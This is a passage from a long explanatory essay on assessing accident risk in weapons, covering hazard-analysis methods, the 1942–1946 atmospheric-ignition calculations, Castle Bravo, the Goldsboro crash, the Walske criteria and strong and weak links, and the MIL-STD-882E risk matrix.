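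The delay is strong evidence, since programme managers rarely accept a six-month delay over a theoretical worry. But the figures come from the method's inventor. Pereira, who was the system's safety officer at the agency, and his two co-authors confirm that the assessment exposed risks from joining the elements together and that managers used it to decide which risks to accept. Their paper doesn't mention the size of the team or a delay. There was also no controlled comparison. Much of the earlier work had looked at individual elements, so a new fault tree for the whole system might have found some of the same flaws.

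A comparison on a Japanese cargo spacecraft gives better evidence on this point. Its engineers had already used fault trees and other analyses to meet NASA's rigorous standards, because the craft would approach the crewed International Space Station. Engineers from Japan's space agency and MIT then applied STPA and found every cause in the fault trees, along with others involving software and human error. Some of the extra causes could be trivial, and MIT is Leveson's own university. She wrote in 2026 that scientific comparisons of the new tools with the old ones are only beginning.

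The evidence is good enough to justify using STPA on any weapon that depends heavily on software, but not as a replacement for fault trees. STPA does not produce a probability, which is needed for some requirements, such as the numerical safety criteria for nuclear weapons.

### What red teams add

Fault tree calculations assume that failures happen by chance. An enemy who wants both interlocks to fail will look for a way to defeat them together, and the figure of one in a million doesn't measure how hard that is. A red team can test this by attacking the actual weapon or a realistic copy. On the truck, it might find weaknesses that wouldn't appear in a parts list or a control diagram, such as a laptop that technicians leave plugged into the computer and a password that is still the manufacturer's default.

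A 2018 GAO report on the cybersecurity of American weapons describes a two-person test team that got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. The weaknesses that red teams exploit are not always fixed afterwards. GAO found that one programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses identified in an earlier assessment of its system.

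Red teams are good at disproving assumptions about how people behave and which systems are connected to each other. A team's failure to break in is weak evidence that a weapon is safe, because the team may just have run out of time or skill. Red teams work best alongside a hazard analysis, which can identify the commands that would do the most damage.

### Can anyone list the accidents in advance?

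All these methods depend on people being able to think of an accident before it happens. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which set out normal accidents theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that this is not always possible, because parts may interact in ways nobody foresaw. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, agrees that traditional hazard analysis does not handle these "system accidents" well, though she thinks better methods can. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). High-reliability researchers, by contrast, maintain that a well-run organisation can keep even such systems safe.

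The false alert of November 1979 is a fair test of the two views. Training data got into the warning computers, and screens at several American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations and concluded within about six minutes that no missiles were coming.

High-reliability researchers can point out that the safeguards worked. Satellites and radars detect missiles by different physical means, so a fault in one should not appear in the other, and the officers knew to check both. The military also learned from the incident and built a testing facility separate from the live computers.

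Sagan's side can answer that the false attack came from the training and testing meant to keep the system reliable. The screens matched because they all drew on the same computers, so they did not independently confirm an attack. This was a common-cause failure, and the officers caught it only by checking the sensors directly. The lesson they learned was also narrow, since a faulty computer chip put false missile counts on the screens again seven months later, in June 1980.

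Perrow and Sagan seem to be right about false alarms, which kept happening in ways that nobody had guarded against. The record tells us very little about whether a false alarm will eventually start a war. If there had been five serious alarms and no launch, that would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of disaster as high as 45 percent per alarm. Few people believe the chance was anywhere near that high, but they have to base that belief on studying the safeguards, because the number of survived alarms is too small to support it.

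*Formal risk assessments and nuclear arms control*, a paper in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, includes a sample fault tree for hypersonic missiles, which are fast, manoeuvrable and able to carry nuclear warheads. In the tree, a technological error leads to nuclear use only if there is a false alarm and nobody detects that it is false. International tension appears on a different branch, under miscalculation. But tension would surely affect the false-alarm branch too, because frightened officers who expect an attack are more likely to believe the alarm. Tension could even cause the alarm, if both sides are moving forces and putting sensors on alert. Multiplying the peacetime probability of a false alarm by the peacetime probability that nobody detects it would therefore understate the risk in a crisis. The paper calls the tree incomplete and says another team might draw a very different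 one. The tree's main value, it says, is that it makes people state assumptions that others can dispute.

### How to recognise a poor analysis

A reader can often spot a poor hazard analysis without following the engineering, by checking when the engineers did it and what they changed because of it. If they changed nothing, the design may be excellent, but it is more likely that they didn't search thoroughly for problems. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft crashed near Kandahar in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official inquiry found that the safety work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe, when it should have looked for features that might be unsafe. Leveson considers this typical of analyses done late, when a serious finding would mean an expensive redesign and everyone hopes there won't be one.

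A very small estimated probability of failure is another reason for suspicion, especially if the analyst multiplied several failure rates without giving evidence that the failures are independent. A chain of causes that ends at "operator error" is also suspect, because a good analyst would go on to ask what the screen was showing the operator.

The written analysis should also let an outsider check the reasoning. Pereira and colleagues' worksheets cite a design document for each factual claim and record why the analysts dismissed or accepted each danger. For the fictional interceptor, for example, the analysts note that a missing "fire enable" command would prevent a launch, which might lose a battle but could not cause an accidental firing.

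Finally, an analysis goes out of date. Leveson argues that most accidents follow a change in the assumptions behind the design, so she proposes recording those assumptions during the analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. For the truck, one assumption might be that crews raise the rail only when they mean to fire. If they start raising it to save time in drills, one of the two interlocks no longer protects anyone, even though the hardware hasn't changed.

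### What learned software does to each method

These methods are already hard to apply to ordinary software because it does not wear out or break at random. It does what its developers intended, and Leveson traces most accidents involving software to wrong or incomplete requirements. The methods are even harder to apply to learned software, because nobody writes its detailed rules; developers train it on examples and then measure how well it does.

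Suppose the army adds to the truck an image classifier that blocks the firing signal when it recognises a friendly vehicle. In an FMEA, the classifier gets a row that reads "gives wrong answer". Engineers can't break that failure down further, because the classifier's millions of internal numbers are not parts with separate ways of failing. The row also doesn't show whether the wrong answers come in fog, at dusk or when someone has painted the vehicle.

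An analyst building a fault tree needs the probability that the classifier will be wrong. Developers can measure an error rate on test pictures, but it holds only where the battlefield resembles those pictures. If the classifier mislabels a picture once, it will usually mislabel it every time, and so will every copy on every truck. A backup classifier trained on the same examples is likely to share many of these mistakes. If each is wrong once in 1,000 times and half of those errors are shared, both will be wrong together about once in 2,000 times, so adding the backup only halves the risk.

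STPA works better because analysts can treat the classifier as one more controller and ask what happens if it blocks a launch wrongly, fails to block one, or responds too late. They don't need to know how it works inside to ask this. They have more difficulty working out why it might give the dangerous answer. Ordinary software stores its information about the world in variables that an engineer can read, but a trained network spreads that information across numbers that engineers can't easily interpret. Retraining can also change what the classifier does without changing the control diagram, so the analysts need a rule that they reopen their analysis after any retraining.

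Red teams can search for pictures that fool an image classifier, which is probably the quickest way to find its odd errors. But retraining the classifier to fix one error may introduce another, so the team has to test it again after each retraining.

Leveson would not allow AI in nuclear command systems, because she sees no way to assure it now or in the foreseeable future. A less strict rule may be enough for a rocket on a truck. Engineers could let the classifier block a launch but never permit one, and keep the key and the rail interlocks outside its control. The older methods would then still work on the parts that prevent an accidental launch. But the classifier could still fail to recognise a friendly vehicle, and a crew who had come to trust it might fire, much as Patriot crews trusted their computers in 2003.

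## Ruling out a catastrophe by calculation before a test

If engineers miss a hazard on paper, a test may still reveal it before the weapon enters service. But when a single test could itself be the disaster, the people in charge have to decide from calculation alone whether to go ahead. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to do this, because some of them feared for a time that the explosion would set fire to the air.

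### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but its heat might also start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which releases energy too. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if fusing nitrogen heated the next layer of air enough to make it fuse as well, the reaction could spread around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the physicists also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

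Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, an expert on how hot matter radiates energy. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, who later led the laboratory's theory division, worked through the problem himself. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, do a more thorough calculation.

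Nitrogen fusion can spread through the air only if it produces energy faster than radiation carries it away. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they throw out fast fragments, which share their energy with nearby nuclei and, less efficiently, with electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays, which escape with their energy because air is transparent to them.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a secret report of August 1946, LA-602. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". As long as this ratio stays above 1, the burning dies out.

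Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic outcome. In one version of the calculation, they also ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature.

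But the margin was not always wide. The safety factor shrinks as the air gets hotter and falls to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), a result the report called "disquieting" (quoted in Wiescher, *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*). Bethe (1946), in an article for the public, put the temperature of the air around an actual bomb at about a million degrees. A bomb able to reach the dangerous range would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the summary of LA-602 reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In a fireball that large, light would also draw energy out of the hot electrons and cool the air further.

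LA-602 ends less confidently than its summary suggests. It concedes that some more complicated kind of burning might still sustain itself, and that even a fire that died within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. The three physicists thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

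### What the physicists knew before the first test

The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, took place in July 1945, thirteen months before the date on LA-602. Bethe maintained that the question was "absolutely clear" by the time of the test, and Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943. On the night of the test, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension.

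The evidence behind this confidence was better on one side of the ratio than on the other. Wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame had confirmed Compton's estimates of how quickly hot matter radiates its energy, according to Wiescher. For the rate of fusion there was only theory. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in 1945 the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. (He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so the comparison suited him.)

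The missing measurements came from an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in the 1950s. They showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the guess was conservative, as intended.

The fear came back in 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley published an alarmed article about it, and the Livermore weapons laboratory redid the calculation by computer. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), a letter from the laboratory's director, describes a simulated 375-megaton bomb. Even when the simulation assumed that nitrogen fused far more readily than anyone had measured, the burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy. A simulated sea with over 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily, did not ignite either. Batzel called ignition of the air or the sea "completely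 impossible".

### Compton's three in a million

As Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) retells the story, Compton decided in advance that the project would continue only if the calculated chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. In a popular version, the physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance and went ahead anyway. That version goes back to an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton.

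Bethe denied even that, saying that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He also said that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. According to Nautilus, it is doubtful how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

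The number probably doesn't come from the physics. LA-602 compares energy gained with energy lost, and nobody can convert that ratio into a probability without also estimating how likely its assumptions are to be wrong. I suspect the story persists because a number is easier to remember than a ratio.

### Two calculations that missed

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with a yield of 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while other accounts give predictions ranging from 4 to 8.

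The designers misjudged the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and most of the rest was lithium-7, whose contribution they had left out. In the explosion, neutrons turned lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that releases a great deal of energy when it fuses, as The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* explains. This reaction supplied most of the energy.

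Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached Marshall Islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The particles were larger and heavier than expected, so they fell sooner and closer to the test site, while they were still extremely radioactive. On Rongelap Atoll, the powdery fallout got into food and children played in it, according to the National Security Archive. The islanders were evacuated two days later.

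Starfish Prime involved a different kind of prediction error. On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. Scientists had predicted that it would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that drives currents through long conductors such as power lines. The pulse was far larger than they expected, according to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*, and in Hawaii, some 800 miles away, it put out hundreds of streetlights and disrupted telephones. The damage on the ground was still modest. Arms Control Wonk (2011) cites a government laboratory's finding that only 1 percent of the streetlights were affected.

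The worse surprise was in orbit, where the Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the blast, forming a radiation belt that lasted for months. Satellites flying through it began to fail. Discover reports that at least six were damaged, including one Soviet satellite, while the American Physical Society says at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit were damaged.

Bravo's designers underestimated its yield by a factor of more than two, even though they knew the field well and a great deal was at stake. An error that size in the fusion rate would have exceeded LA-602's narrowest safety factor of 1.6. The argument against ignition could tolerate such errors because its assumptions already exaggerated the danger, and because the air around a real bomb would be about 100,000 times cooler than in the worrying case. Bravo's designers made a best estimate of the yield, with no comparable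 allowance for something they had left out. If they had also calculated the maximum yield, with all the fuel reacting, they would probably have cleared a much larger area.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A very small calculated risk can be misleading even if every step looks right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that its own argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

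P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term is the risk stated in the report, multiplied by the chance that the report is right. The second is the risk of disaster if the report is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong.

Suppose a report calculates the risk of disaster as one in a billion, but such arguments have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and disaster would have a 1-in-100 chance if this one were. The chance of disaster through a flawed argument is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the report's figure and makes up nearly all of the total risk, so calculating the report's figure more precisely would make no practical difference.

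A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is probably not too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.

Even if the arithmetic is right, a calculation can also be wrong because the model omits something, as Bravo's did, or because the underlying theory is inadequate. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Radioactivity, which supplies additional heat, was then unknown, so checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake.

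Particle accelerators raised a fear closer to that of 1942. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people worried that it might create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

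The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. The same gap limits what anyone can learn from Trinity not having burned the atmosphere.

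The most extreme probability figures are the least informative. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 paper on how courts might handle dangerous experiments, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that figure is 10³¹ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

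### Objections

If the argument behind a calculated risk of one in a billion is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower, because the estimate is already close to zero. The objection that a flawed argument may just as easily have overstated the risk applies to a calculated risk of 40 percent, but not to one this small.

Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They argue that no known mechanism connects the pencil to the disaster, so holding on to it is just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel. This seems right, but it applies only where no mechanism is known. Teller had described one, so somebody had to examine it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same objection in connection with artificial intelligence and considers it irrelevant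 there, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows what value to use for P(X|not A). The example used 1 in 100. If the value were one in a million, the second term would shrink to one in a billion, and the total would be only double the report's figure. The alarming result therefore depends heavily on the number with the least evidence behind it.

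"Not A", the case in which the argument is flawed, covers misprints as well as fatal blunders, and most flaws are harmless. After repairing the collider argument, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The risk to the atmosphere depends on the chance of an error large enough to overcome the whole margin, which is much smaller than the chance of any error at all.

The formula still applies to Bethe's insistence that ignition was impossible, which only sets the first term to zero. But the second term for ignition is now extremely small, because the measurements, the exaggerated simulations and the behaviour of stars, which contain the same elements at far higher temperatures, are all evidence against ignition. The physicists had less of this evidence in 1945, so the formula mattered more then.

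The paper acknowledges that its argument also applies to its own reasoning. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that its method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, and a 10 percent chance that the true figure is one in 100,000. The weighted average is still about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

### What makes such a calculation credible

Adding a second, independent argument helps more than making the first more precise. If the second is as reliable as the first and their flaws are unrelated, the risk in the worked example falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 90 million. But two arguments can share flaws, as the truck's interlocks shared a junction box. If 5 percent of the flaws are common to both, the risk falls only to about one in two million.

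Bethe's 1946 article offered two arguments, one based on nuclear theory and the other on the stars. He acknowledged that the second was only supplementary, because physicists' knowledge of temperatures inside stars was itself theoretical. The Large Hadron Collider's safety analysis went further, with three arguments in sequence, each needed only if the earlier ones failed.

The people assessing the risk should be independent, as well as their arguments. Ord and colleagues suggest adding a red team that tries to show the danger is real, and having it and the assessors criticise each other's work over several rounds. The Manhattan Project partly did this, since Teller both raised the concern and helped to answer it, but the people checking the bomb all worked for the project that was building it. The experimenters who made the later Oak Ridge measurements had less reason to hope for a particular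 answer, because for security reasons nobody told them directly why the numbers mattered.

The calculation should use bounds instead of best estimates wherever possible. A bound is a figure that the true value should not exceed, such as LA-602's assumption about how readily nitrogen fuses. If the result is still safe with every quantity at its bound, errors in those quantities no longer matter much. Bounds cannot cover processes missing from the model, which is why LA-602's remark about other modes of burning was worth making.

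Somebody should also state the acceptable risk before seeing the result. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster must be below about one in 6.5 million, even ignoring future generations. By the same calculation, Compton's supposed limit of three in a million would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. If that limit had been written down beforehand, others could at least have disputed it.

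A threshold is useful only if someone can stop the test when the calculation fails to meet it. In 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger but could not stop the launch, and the shuttle broke apart. Bethe wanted a detailed new assessment before the test of any improved bomb, which would have given officials a regular chance to refuse. They would have needed to examine the reasons for haste as well as the physics. For example, Buck's article describes Compton weighing the end of the world against slavery under the Nazis, but Germany had already surrendered by the time of the Trinity test.

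## Turning a feared accident into a safety requirement

A safety requirement sets a limit on how likely a feared accident may be, and engineers then have to design the weapon to stay within it. The requirement gives officials grounds to refuse to buy a weapon that exceeds the limit, just as a threshold written down before a test gives them grounds to refuse the test. American nuclear weapons have some of the strictest requirements of this kind, partly because of a bomber crash in 1961.

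### The switch at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell out. The crew had not armed either bomb. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints an account of what happened next by Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the electrical and safety systems of American nuclear weapons.

A pin held the bomb's generator in a safe state. It could only slide out sideways, so a simple fall would not dislodge it, but the crew could pull it out with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the pin from one bomb. The bomb dropped away and its generator supplied power. Pressure switches registered the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not detonate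 because a switch the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe".

In 1969 Parker Jones of Sandia reviewed the 1961 Goldsboro accident in a document headed "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". He counted four safety mechanisms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). One had no effect in the air, and the aircraft's break-up defeated two more. He wrote that only a "simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that in 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk a "negligible factor", partly because four separate mechanisms had to operate before a bomb would explode.

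The break-up was a common-cause failure, though most of the devices it defeated were working properly. Pressure switches and timers can distinguish a falling bomb from one in storage, but they can't detect whether anyone meant to drop it.

The last switch was not very dependable either. A film Sandia made for its staff mentions about thirty incidents in which the same type of switch had operated by accident. Nobody can turn that into a probability without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but it is a worrying record for the only remaining safeguard on a hydrogen bomb. The second bomb's switch is another reason for doubt, because the impact turned it to "armed". That bomb's parachute had not opened, so its high-voltage battery never started, and the impact also happened to break the switch's contacts.

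### Writing down a limit

Sandia had tried to define an acceptable risk before the crash. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, describes a proposal to tolerate accidental detonations as long as they killed, on average, about as many Americans a year as hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. Hellman does not endorse the comparison, and it omits a risk that natural disasters don't pose. A Sandia study warned in 1959 that an accidental explosion might be mistaken for the start of a nuclear war.

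Two more crashes, at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968, scattered radioactive material outside American bases. The United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on alert the day after the Thule crash. That March, Carl Walske, the chairman of the Pentagon committee that dealt with the weapons laboratories, issued new limits on premature detonation. The Walske criteria, which Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reprints, allow a chance of:

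- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- one in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a fire or a crash.

Both limits apply until the weapon receives its prearm signal, which for a missile warhead is the acceleration of launch.

A further criterion from 1968 concerns one-point safety. A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which has to go off in a precise pattern to squeeze the nuclear material. A bullet or a hard impact might set it off at a single point. If that happens, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design itself must meet this limit, without relying on a removable safety device.

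The risk a limit allows depends greatly on whether it applies per weapon, per year or per accident. In an arsenal of 30,000 weapons, a limit of one in a billion per weapon allows a chance of about one in 33,000 that any of them will explode by accident in normal conditions during their lifetimes. If Walske had allowed one in a million per weapon, the chance would have been 3 percent.

The government also had safety standards without numerical limits. In 1990 the Energy Department required "positive measures" to prevent accidental detonation, but the same order defined "prevent" as minimising the possibility, without absolute assurance. A numerical limit at least shows what probability of an accident the government is willing to accept.

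### Strong links and weak links

In 1972 Sandia developed a standard way to meet Walske's limits, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. Its designers surround the firing circuits with a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The only ways in are through strong links, which are switches built to stay shut in an accident. In an intended launch:

1. The operators enter coded information, and the weapon system sends a unique signal to one strong link. The signal's pattern is one that lightning, a short circuit or a power cable is extremely unlikely to imitate.
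2. Sensors detect the acceleration, spin or path of a real flight and open the other strong link.
3. Power passes through both strong links to a weak link, a part such as a capacitor that the weapon needs in order to detonate.

Sandia Lab News (2013) reports that each strong link in one missile warhead opens a shutter inside the weapon. One shutter is electrical and the other magnetic, so a single fault is less likely to open both.

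Wolfgang, a Sandia engineer, shows how the design is meant to meet the numerical safety requirements. In normal conditions, an ordinary safety switch and two strong links block stray signals. Each has at most a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly letting a signal through, so the chance that all three do is at most one in a billion. If a road accident drops a live power line on the warhead, the analyst assumes that the ordinary switch has failed, and the chance that both strong links let the signal through is at most one in a million.

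A fuel fire would eventually destroy the strong links. The weak link is designed to fail first, at a lower temperature, so that the weapon can no longer fire by the time electricity could get past the strong links. Wolfgang compares this to a race to melt between an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock.

This design would probably have helped at Goldsboro. A sensor designed to detect the path of a dropped bomb might have been triggered by the accident, because the bomb did drop. But nobody had sent the unique signal, and a falling bomb would not have produced it by chance.

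Sandia preferred general principles to a list of accidents partly because accidents kept surprising it. In 1964 a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy runway and caught fire, exposing the weapons to severe cold and then intense heat, a combination the designers had not planned for.

### Codes against unauthorised use

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. It protects against people who have the weapon but no authority to use it. The United States first developed the locks for weapons based overseas. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, arming requires two different codes, entered at or near the same time, so that one person can't do it alone.

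Such locks can delay firing, or prevent it if the codes do not arrive, and the services did not all accept the same controls. The Navy long controlled some of its weapons with a removable part kept by the local commander, but considered that arrangement "intolerable" for submarine missiles because it delayed firing. In 1990 submarine crews still needed an outside order to launch, but they could physically launch without an outside code. An earlier safety review had found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch a Polaris missile by tampering with the metal shields around its circuits. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes, according to a Sandia history released by the National Security Archive.

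### Why tests cannot prove one in a million

Suppose testers try a safety device n times and it never fails. If its true chance of failing is p on each trial, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that remains consistent with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that gives a clean run only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Testers therefore need 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of one failure in 1,000, and three million to support a claim of one in a million. If the device fails once, they need about 4.7 million trials to support the one-in-a-million claim.

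By the 3/n rule, proving a chance of one in a million would mean burning or crushing about three million warheads without a nuclear explosion, which is impractical. Wolfgang says the proof would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, which is too few by that rule but already more than the laboratories would ever make. The accident record is much weaker evidence. The United States counts 32 nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion, and that is consistent with a chance as high as 9 percent per accident. The real bound is higher, because several of the weapons contained no nuclear material at the time.

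Designers get round the problem partly by dividing the task. If two strong links in series each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, about 3,000 clean trials of each would be enough, provided the two fail independently. Much of the proof then depends on the argument for independence rather than on testing. Brewer, a Sandia safety engineer, writes that with independent layers a system's safety "can be asserted" to meet strict requirements, which is more accurate than saying it can be demonstrated.

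Engineers can rely on a wide margin between the temperatures at which weak and strong links fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that in 20 oven tests the weak links fail between 190 and 210°C, while the strong links survive to at least 500°C. Those 20 successes alone would only rule out a failure rate above about one in seven. But the gap between the two kinds of link is more than ten times the variation among the weak links, which is good physical evidence that the weak links will fail first. This reasoning holds only if a fire heats both kinds alike, so designers put them in the same part of the weapon.

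Laboratories combine these arguments with fault trees, experiments on damaged parts, and red teams, but the one-in-a-million figure is still not a measurement. In the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a panel of physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, concluded that it was "physically impossible" to confirm such figures for every contingency. They still thought the calculations worthwhile for finding the largest risks. Sandia was confident that one strong link was good to about one in 1,000, so it had to fit two to meet the one-in-a-million limit.

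### What the Drell panel found

By 1990, 22 years after Walske set his limits, only 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had the system of strong and weak links. The rest did not meet the limits and were waiting for retirement or modernisation. New three-dimensional computer simulations had also shown that earlier two-dimensional ones could be misleading, and that some warheads were more likely to detonate by accident than their designers had believed.

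The panel also worried about plutonium, for which no numerical limit existed. Even without a nuclear explosion, a crash can detonate a warhead's conventional explosive and spread plutonium over about 100 square kilometres. Conventional explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles an hour. Laboratories had developed an insensitive explosive that needs an impact at about 1,200 miles an hour, but only a quarter of the stockpile contained it.

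Some of the weapons without insensitive explosive were old, but the W88 warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile was still in early production. Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so it makes a warhead bigger and heavier. To use it, the Navy would have had to accept slightly smaller yields, lose perhaps 10 percent of the missile's range, or carry seven warheads instead of eight. In 1983 officials chose the conventional explosive. They judged the safety benefit of the insensitive type to be minor because the missiles were handled at isolated bases.

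That judgement was defensible at the time, but the design made it riskier. The warheads sat in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant could detonate if a crew dropped the missile while loading it. A safer propellant would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 percent. The panel said that nobody had the data to show whether, or how well, the W88 met modern standards. It did not call the weapon unsafe, but it wanted those who claimed that a weapon was safe to have to prove it.

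### The general standard, MIL-STD-882E

Most American weapons programmes use a more general procedure, set out in the Defense Department standard MIL-STD-882E, which covers hardware and software from design to disposal. The current text dates from 27 September 2023, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. A U.S. Air Force (2026) safety instruction issued in May still relies on the standard. A 2024 review found 62 gaps in it, and slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, outline a possible revision.

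Analysts grade each hazard by the worst harm it could credibly cause. A catastrophic hazard could cause a death or permanent total disability. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital, a marginal one could cost someone a day's work, and a negligible one less than that. The standard also has thresholds for financial and environmental damage. Analysts then estimate how likely the accident is over the life of one item, and read the risk level from a matrix. The numerical ranges here are the standard's examples, and a programme can adopt others:

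| Chance over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

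Engineers should then reduce the risk, and the standard ranks the remedies from best to worst:

1. choose a design without the hazard;
2. alter the design to make the accident less likely or less harmful;
3. add a safety device;
4. add a warning device;
5. rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

The remedies near the bottom depend on people noticing and remembering things, often under stress.

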